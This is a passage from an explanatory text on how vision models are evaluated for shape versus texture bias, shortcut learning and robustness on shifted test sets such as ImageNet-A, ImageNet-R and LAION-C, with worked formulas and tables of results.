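This casts doubt on the human shape bias of about 96%, since people may often have chosen the shape because they couldn't identify the texture. The 2018 filter for recognisable textures tested only whether networks could recognise them. The objection applies less to the networks' texture bias, because people could usually see the shape, yet the networks mostly followed the texture. In some images, though, the shape is hard to make out too, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

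People answered by clicking on icons that were essentially silhouettes, which may also have favoured shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the icons led unsure participants to match outlines. Their own experiment used written category names, but they did not repeat the conflict test with those names, so the size of the effect is unknown. The icons can't have influenced the networks, which never saw them.

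### What do the ratio and the list of answers leave out?

A ratio doesn't measure how well a model recognises each cue, as the example of 8% and 2% against 80% and 20% showed. A model's score can therefore rise because the model has become worse at recognising texture.

A network's shape bias can rise while its recognition gets worse. In *adversarial training*, developers train a network on images with small alterations chosen to make it fail. Kim and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22%, compared with 74% for a strongly adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained network was worse at recognising both shape and texture when they tested each separately. When they stored networks at lower numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2, shape bias also rose while ImageNet accuracy fell.

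Reporting the shares of shape and texture answers separately, as Hermann and colleagues did, solves part of this problem. But the two cues still compete within each image, so a low share of shape answers does not show that the network can't recognise the shape.

Doshi and colleagues built a shape test without that competition. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to show a wolf, for example, and another way to show an elephant. A model gets credit only if it identifies both pictures, so with nine possible categories the chance score is 1/81, or about 1.2%. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, while a version of SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text, scored 77.8%. Training on stylised images raised the usual shape-bias score considerably but had little or no effect on scores in this test.

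The usual score also depends on which answers count, because it ignores ImageNet classes outside the 16 categories. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image with the shape of a cat and the texture of a dog. Because rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, the network gets credit for recognising the cat, even though its top answer was "rabbit".

In tests by Kim and colleagues, convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21% when all classes were allowed. Restricting the networks to 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, but the shape bias of the standard ResNet-50 rose only from just under 20% to 22%. The restriction gives networks the same choices that people had. *The Shape of Events* (2026) keeps the restricted list but adds tests that scramble patches of the image or leave only the shape.

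### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts by weakening one cue in an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy falls. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts.
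- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the images after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. Each person saw at most one version of a photograph, so they couldn't recognise a scrambled cat from having seen the original. The score, relative accuracy, is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

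| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and is not inherently biased towards texture. The model relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, corn and stone walls.

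The 80% and 28% are hard to compare because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A network could rely heavily on texture and still do well with the half that remained. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

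The disagreement is partly about definitions. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a small part, such as an ear, as local shape, but style transfer can copy such an outline as part of the "texture". Both experiments' results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on small-scale detail, which could be called either local shape or texture.

Results for newer training methods are also evidence against a fixed bias in convolutional networks. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy on images without local shape from 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. Some of the gain may come from training on alterations that resemble the test, since modern recipes can include steps such as blanking out squares of the image.

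The training data matter too. Burgert and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 networks trained on medical and satellite images, with a correction for the number of classes:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten classes, for instance, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 50%. Removing colour caused a substantial drop on most of the medical datasets. The satellite networks relied on texture more than the other two groups, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas.

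### Scoring each cue on its own

In their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues instead show a network one cue at a time and measure how highly it ranks the correct class. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The set is based on 300 source photographs per category, or 6,000 in total.

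To make a shape image, they isolate the object, blur its interior to remove texture and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them. Separate groups of people labelled these images and the original conflict images. Kappa was 0.98 on the shape images and about 0.80 on the texture images.

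The network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the score is the *mean reciprocal rank* of the correct class:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

Here N is the number of shape images and r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images. If the correct class comes first, second and tenth on three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Ordinary accuracy would be 33%, because it counts second place and hundredth place as equally wrong. Kim and colleagues also calculate a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but the separate scores show whether a network is good at both or at neither.

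The table compares these scores with the usual shape bias for four versions of ResNet-50:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe with mixed and distorted images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

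The network trained with the modern recipe had the highest shape sensitivity of the four, but the usual shape-bias score did not reflect this because the network also became better at recognising texture. The network with the highest shape bias had the lowest shape sensitivity. The standard network's sensitivities to shape and texture were almost equal, which gives little support for a strong texture bias.

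BagNet-9, with its 9-by-9-pixel patches, also scored as expected, at 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Kim and colleagues ran a broader check by comparing training methods. The methods they expected to favour shape all raised shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, while adversarial training had no significant effect. The conflict images and the suppression method of Burgert and colleagues gave less consistent patterns. But the comparison assumes that the expectations were right, so it can't fully validate the benchmark.

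REFINED-BIAS also takes its shape and texture scores from different categories, so it never tests which cue a network follows when both are present. A network might recognise the outline of a clock well and still use texture to classify a photograph of a cat. The outlines also omit most information about depth, and white lines on black look little like the networks' training photographs. Convolutional networks ranked the correct class first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, so the outlines were usable but hard to classify.

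### Strong evidence or extra weight?

A model may follow a cue because the cue is strong evidence or because the model gives that kind of evidence extra weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates these two explanations in cases where text and image conflict. For example, a model might be asked the colour of the sky when a passage describes it as grey and a photograph shows it as blue.

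The method first measures the model's preference without any conflict between text and image. The model receives the question alone, then with only the passage, then with only the image. Each time, the method calculates the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the text answer's probability to the image answer's probability. A positive value favours the text and a negative one favours the image. The result for the question alone is the prior, π₀. Subtracting the prior from the other two results gives the strength of the text evidence, e_T, and of the image evidence, e_V.

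They then predict the log-odds when the model receives both sources:

s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

The weights β_T and β_V describe how much the model uses each kind of evidence. If both equal 1, the model combines the sources like a Bayesian observer who treats them as independent. If β_T/β_V is above 1, the model gives extra weight to text.

Suppose the prior is 0, the text evidence is 3 and the image evidence is −2, with weights of 0.6 for text and 0.8 for images. The weighted sum is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% probability of choosing the text's answer, even though the model gives images more weight. If blurring weakens the image evidence to −0.5, the sum becomes 1.4 and the probability rises to 80%, although the weights have not changed.

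Barua and colleagues tested this formula on four open-weight models, using 2,765 conflicts. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, each to varying degrees, and estimated the weights from cases with at most one source degraded. For new examples with both sources degraded, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' log-odds. A rule that followed the more confident source did clearly worse, as did one that fixed both weights at 1. When the researchers instead blacked out parts of the images or made the passages less relevant, the same weights worked almost as well as newly fitted ones.

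Separating the weight a model gives to images and text from the strength of the evidence in each explains why the same model can seem to favour images on one dataset and text on another. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two thirds as much weight as images on both scanned documents and real-world scenes. On clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the image evidence for the documents, but 2.88 times as strong for the scenes. After weighting, these ratios became 0.95 and 1.94, so the model favoured images for the documents and text for the scenes.

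The formula does not explain why models have different weights, and it fitted Gemma3 less well than the other three. Barua and colleagues did not vary the models' prior beliefs independently of the evidence. They also did not test shape against texture, but the same method could help there. A shape-bias score combines how recognisable each cue is with how much weight the network gives it, and measuring responses to each cue alone would help to separate the two.

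### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Much of the interest in shape bias comes from the hope that shape-based models will cope better with unfamiliar images. The original 2018 study supported this, finding that training on stylised images improved robustness to image corruptions, a result *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) still cites. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks, which had a strong shape bias, outperformed standard ones on stylised images and silhouettes. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reported that early training on shape increased shape bias and improved accuracy on 17 shifted test sets.

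The network that Lu and colleagues trained on images imitating human visual development also became more robust. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, its accuracy was about twice that of an ordinary network. Under one standard adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. Some of the gain could come directly from the training images, since a network that has seen blurred pictures should cope better with blur. That explains the gain under noise less well, because the training schedule didn't include noise. Still, an experiment that changes the training data can't show that shape bias itself caused the improvement.

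Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared the shape bias of 48 versions of ResNet-50, which differed only in training, with their performance on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar depictions such as sketches, and adversarial attacks. Models with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary images. Among models without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation only with performance on the unfamiliar depictions. Among adversarially trained models, performance on those depictions and on attacks was best at a shape bias of about 50% and worse at higher scores.

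The choice of models seems to explain part of the disagreement. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models with many different architectures and found that shape bias had a correlation of 0.62 with robustness to noise and 0.32 with relying on the object instead of the background. Scores on their rearranged-picture test correlated more strongly with both, at 0.81 and 0.76. But architectures differ in many ways besides their use of shape, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that many such correlations disappeared when they kept the architecture fixed.

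Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that becomes more sensitive to both shape and texture can become more accurate without any rise in its score. Kim and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues. They measured ordinary ImageNet accuracy, however, so the result doesn't show that sensitivity to both cues makes a model robust.

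Whether relying on shape helps also depends on the images. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network with a shape-biased one whose filters covered a wider area. They retrained only the final layer of each for six small datasets. The shape-biased network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches (57.6% vs. 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% vs. 92.9%), but less accurate on photographs of dog breeds, which often have similar outlines (45.0% vs. 71.5%).

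## What does a drop in accuracy on a shifted test set show?

The sketches and silhouettes used to test shape-based models are examples of shifted test sets. Accuracy sometimes falls on such a set because the model relied on a cue that the new images lack. It can also fall because the new images are harder, because some labels are wrong, or because the researchers deliberately collected images that models misclassify.

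### Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues wanted a test that models could not pass using easy cues such as a typical background. They started with 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that any mistake would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. For each class, they downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, relying on users' labels and tags.

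They then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to appear at most 15 times. Graduate students then chose clear photographs from what was left. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, the first filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80.

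This method, called *adversarial filtering*, produced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on the set, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. While looking through the candidate photographs, they noticed errors that suggested shortcuts. For example, networks seemed to associate snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

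### Paintings, cartoons and sculptures

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own instructions had asked for photographs only. To build ImageNet-R, the researchers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had crowd workers, then graduate students, check the results. ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of the renditions correctly, compared with 92.1% of ordinary images from the same classes.

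Several other sets appear alongside these two. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes ObjectNet as having about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, with 113 of its 313 classes also in ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of strength.

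Current models do far better than the early networks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, tested several that classify images by matching them with text, without any training on the specific task:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L | 83.6% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 73.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 83.8% | 85.6% | 95.8% | 76.0% |
| IronViT, standard attention | 83.3% | 82.0% | 94.1% | 71.2% |
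| C-RADIOv4 | 81.1% | 80.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

All four score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, while ImageNet-R has 200 that are easier to tell apart. The higher scores therefore don't show that cartoons are easier for them to classify than photographs. To measure a drop, researchers need to compare accuracy on the same classes.

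### How large a drop should one expect?

A more accurate model will usually do better on a shifted set too, even if nothing has made it more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on the shifted set beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

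Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the expected shifted accuracy. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues plotted models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method and fitted a straight line. They used log-odds rather than raw percentages, so the line has the form

ln(β / (1 − β)) = a · ln(x / (1 − x)) + b

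where x is ordinary accuracy and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept.

They illustrate the need for this with two hypothetical models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted set and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the odds of a correct answer typically halve on the shifted set, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = −ln 2. The first model's ordinary odds are 4 to 1, so its expected odds on the shifted set are 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. Its actual accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is 8.3 percentage points. The second model's expected odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points. The second model is more accurate than the first on the shifted set, but less accurate than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

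Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models this way. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet very well (r² = 0.95) and almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in much the same way as the original. Most methods for improving robustness, such as training on distorted images, gave little or no effective robustness on these sets. Training on larger and more varied data helped only sometimes. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but one trained on 300 million other images lost 0.2. Training on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet reduced accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

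A training method can produce positive effective robustness and still lower accuracy on the shifted test set. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set that a training method causes.

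Effective robustness alone is weak evidence of whether a model relies on shortcuts. If all ordinary ImageNet models rely on the same shortcut, the fitted line already includes its effect on accuracy, so each of them scores near zero. A model above the line could be using a better rule or a different shortcut that still works on the shifted test set.

The collection method can also affect the size of the drop. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. According to Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points. Attributing the whole original drop to shortcuts would have been a mistake, because it came largely from how the images were selected.

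### What adversarial filtering builds in

ImageNet-A takes this selection much further. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so ResNet-50 scores 0% on it. Any classifier would score 0% on a set of its mistakes, so ResNet-50's own drop is not evidence that it relies on shortcuts.

The scores of other networks show how much their mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's. If two classifiers each get 90% of photographs right and make their mistakes independently, the second should still score 90% on the photographs that the first gets wrong. DenseNet-121 scored about 2% on photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so their mistakes overlap heavily. The overlap could come from a shared shortcut or from photographs that are hard for any network of that generation, for instance because the object is tiny.

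Taori and colleagues found that the usual straight line does not fit ImageNet-A. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's 76%, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They compare this to Swag, an adversarially filtered language test of common sense. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Filtering a test against one model can therefore make it look harder than it is for later models.

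### Why is ImageNet-A hard?

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that much of ImageNet-A's difficulty came from backgrounds. Its objects often fill less of the picture than those in ImageNet, and their surroundings are more cluttered or unusual. For example, most stingrays in ImageNet are in water, while some in ImageNet-A are lying on a shore.

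They first looked at which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. For about 70% of the mistakes in a small sample, the most influential area did not overlap with the object. They then added a system that finds regions likely to contain objects, classifies each region separately, and picks the class with the highest confidence in any region. This raised the accuracy of a strong classifier, EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp, from 44.70% to 53.95% on ImageNet-A. The classifier could recognise many of the objects it had missed when given the region containing them.

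Finding an object removes background, but it also makes the object larger, because the system enlarges the region before classifying it. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues had volunteers crop the objects by hand. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2% with the crops enlarged to the standard input size, and to 16.9% with the objects kept at roughly their original size. They attribute about 17 points of the gain to removing background and the other 8 to enlarging the object.

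The 17 points may be an overestimate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these photographs because ResNet-50 failed on them, so almost any change to the input could turn some wrong answers into right ones. Larger input images and a little extra training raised ResNet-50's score from 0% to 3.9% with the backgrounds still in place. EfficientNet-B7 is a better test because nobody used it to filter the set. It improved from 38.1% to 49.3% after cropping, with the input size adjusted to limit the change in object size. Background therefore seems to matter, though exactly how much is uncertain.

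Background can affect a network's accuracy even when the network has not learned a shortcut. A network that relies on water to recognise stingrays has learned a shortcut, and will fail when a stingray is on land. But a network may also miss a small animal because other objects dominate the picture. Some photographs in the test set had no single right answer. One labelled "lynx" also showed chairs, and "chair" is another of the 200 classes. Others had wrong labels, including an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance and a "cucumber" picture that showed eyeshades. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs with problems like these, about 1.7% of the set, which is too few to explain the overall drop.

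Background did not explain all of the errors either. Li and colleagues made a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the object takes up about as much of the picture as it does in ImageNet. They again kept only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. The strongest classifier scored 49.6%, compared with 79.5% and 76.7% for two people who had practised on the classes. The remaining errors seemed to involve unusual shapes, texture and partly hidden objects.

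### Several changes at once

A cartoon of a lighthouse differs from a photograph in texture, colour, proportions, lighting and often background, so we can't tell from the drop on ImageNet-R which difference caused the errors. Changing how a network is trained gives better evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two methods that distort the training images in varied ways, which makes texture a less reliable cue. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 36.1% to 46.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes stayed at about 92%. Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images raised ImageNet-R accuracy by only about one point. These results suggest that reliance on texture caused part of the drop, although the distortions could have helped in other ways too.

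Hendrycks and colleagues also built test sets that change one recorded factor at a time. In one experiment, a network learns to recognise types of business from photographs of North American storefronts, and the test sets vary the year, the camera or the country. Error rates roughly doubled on French storefronts, while the year and camera had much less effect. None of the methods for distorting training images, including some that had helped on ImageNet-R, helped much with the change of country. Changing the country still alters more than one visual cue, since French storefronts differ in both architecture and design.

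### When the shortcut survives the shift

A model can also pass a shifted test because its shortcut still works there, as the star-and-moon example showed. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real photographs.

They studied *frequency shortcuts*. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, called frequencies, that have different spacings and directions. Widely spaced waves produce broad patches of light and dark, and closely spaced waves produce fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to recognise a class, and it often corresponds to a texture.

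Wang and colleagues searched for such sets by dividing the frequencies into blocks and trying many random combinations, each keeping 60% of the blocks. They filtered training images to keep only the frequencies in each combination, then selected the combinations that gave the lowest error for each class. They repeated the search within the selected frequencies, using smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies were left (0.6⁶ is 0.047). They counted a class as having a shortcut if a network still recognised it well from images filtered in this way.

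Networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on classes without them when tested on ordinary ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. These sets largely preserve texture, so the shortcuts still help. On ImageNet-R, where the texture is missing or different, networks did worse on the classes with shortcuts than on those without, and on ImageNet-Sketch there was little difference. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet-C by using a shortcut that would fail on cartoons.

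This method measures cue sensitivity more directly than reliance. A network that can recognise a class from a few frequencies may still use other information when it sees the whole image. One transformer-based network, CCT, showed the most frequency shortcuts of those tested, yet scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. The extra information in the whole image sometimes seems to reduce accuracy. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete images of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones. Classes with frequency shortcuts may also be easier in general, although this would not explain why they did worse on ImageNet-R.

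### Training on the web

ImageNet-R is a shifted test set for models trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains hardly any paintings or cartoons. Many newer models train on images from the web, which include plenty of both. A high score from one of these models may mean only that it trained on similar pictures.

Researchers distinguish two forms of this *test-set contamination*. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies or near-copies of the test images. In domain contamination, the training data contain other images of the same kind, such as cartoons of different lighthouses.

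CLIP models were known for their high effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced this to the kind of training data rather than the amount. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) then tested for sample contamination by removing training images that closely resembled the test images. CLIP still did well, so near-copies could not explain most of its performance. But the removal left many sketches and paintings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the method could remove similar dog sketches and leave sketches of cats.

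Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a large web collection, as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a conservative count, renditions made up 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION (about 16 million images), compared with 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000). Even without its near-copies, the collection from the 2023 study was at least 6.4% renditions.

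When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen renditions in training. They also found that several test sets contained images from the wrong domain, including at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R. This can raise the score of a model that handles only natural images well.

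CLIP can transfer some knowledge between domains. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested CLIP on classes it had not seen in a particular style, although it had seen other classes in that style. It had limited success in recognising them, and did worse than a model that had seen those classes in that style.

Training on cartoons is a sensible solution for a user who wants a model that recognises cartoons. But after that training, a good score on ImageNet-R doesn't show that the model has learned a rule that works on an unfamiliar style. The model might have learned one set of textures for photographs and another set of surface cues for cartoons.

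### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Blur, noise and compression defects are common on the web too, so ImageNet-C has the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, responded with six artificial distortions that a model is unlikely to have met in training:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
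- Glitched shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels, from easy to almost impossible. Li and colleagues applied the distortions to 273 images in each of 16 broad classes, giving about 131,000 test images. LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections).

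Nineteen people classified some of the images in a darkened booth, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The table shows average accuracy over all five levels. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

| Distortion | EVA-G, a large vision transformer | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, modern training | Best person | Average person |
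|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
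| All six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The best model beat the best person overall, mainly because of its results on the luminance, shapes and stickers distortions. People did better on mosaics and glitched images. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are no longer current models.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distortions destroyed too much information. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on training images with the same six distortions, and its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. The mosaics therefore retained enough information for a model to do much better, though the fine-tuned model may have used cues that people would not.

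High accuracy on LAION-C does not rule out shortcuts. At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify the image from the background still visible. A model that labels an image "boat" because it shows a patch of sea would score as robust while relying on an unintended cue. The models' mistakes also only partly matched people's. LAION-C is a better test of how models cope with unfamiliar distortions than of which cues they use.

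### Animals in unusual places

CounterAnimal, released in 2024, uses ordinary photographs to test CLIP models for one shortcut, relying on the background. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes. One part shows the animals against common backgrounds and the other against uncommon ones, such as grass for a polar bear. A model that does worse on the uncommon backgrounds may be using this shortcut.

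The two parts contain different photographs, so they may differ in more than background. For instance, an animal in an unusual place might be further from the camera or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the accuracy gaps originally reported for CLIP models cannot be due to background alone.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the same photographs in a stricter design. It takes pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier with one species always on snow and the other always on grass. It then swaps the backgrounds. A classifier that relied entirely on background would get every swapped photograph wrong, while guessing would give 50%. A score well below 50% is much stronger evidence for this shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy. But the result shows what a model learns when background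 is a perfect cue in the training data, not how much it relied on backgrounds before this training.

Another way to separate the two is to keep the object and change only the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does this for 33 classes, from African elephants to warplanes, placing each on the same range of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes. Differences in the object's size or pose then can't explain a change in the model's answer, although the editing may leave unnatural edges or lighting.

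## Does the answer change when one detail is edited?

Pictures of the same elephant on snow, in a forest and in a living room form a matched set. If x₀ is the original and y₀ its correct answer, the set is

M = {(x₀, y₀), (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m)}

where x₁ to x_m are the edited versions, each with its own correct answer.

Some edits should leave the answer unchanged (y_i = y₀), such as moving a cow from a meadow to a beach or changing a person's name in an arithmetic question. If the model's answer changes, it depends on something irrelevant. Other edits should change the answer (y_i ≠ y₀), such as replacing "thrilling" with "tedious" in a film review while keeping the plot summary and the actors' names. If the model's answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on the words that matter and may depend on something the edit didn't change.

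A model can pass either test for a bad reason. A classifier that answers "cow" to every image will never change its answer when the background changes. In a task with two classes, a model that reversed its answer after any edit would seem to respond correctly to every reversed review.

Some edits to a mathematics problem should change the answer, and others should not. Suppose Sam buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils, which leaves 31. Renaming Sam, or adding that 2 of the pencils are shorter than the rest, should not affect the answer. A model that answers 29 after the second edit has subtracted the 2 just because it appeared in the text. Changing 12 to 10 makes the correct answer 25, and a model that still answers 31 may have memorised the original problem.

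### Scoring the whole set

*Contrast consistency* is the share of matched sets in which the model gets every item right:

consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[every item in set i is correct]

N is the number of sets, and the bracket counts as 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

A model with 90% accuracy on individual items makes 40 errors on 100 sets of four items. If every error falls in a different set, 40 sets fail and consistency is 60%. If the errors fill ten sets completely, consistency is 90%. If the errors are independent, all four answers in a set are correct with probability 0.9⁴, so expected consistency is about 65.6%. In general, for item accuracy a and sets of k items, consistency is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative.

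Consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every item correctly, can fall well below accuracy even without a shortcut. With 90% accuracy and independent errors, it would be 81% for pairs and 66% for sets of four. It is therefore more informative to compare consistency with the score that independent errors would produce. Suppose each set is a pair with opposite correct answers, and the model's answer does not depend on the edited detail. The model then gets exactly one item right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Coin tossing would also give 50% accuracy, but its consistency would be 25%.

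### Contrast sets written by experts

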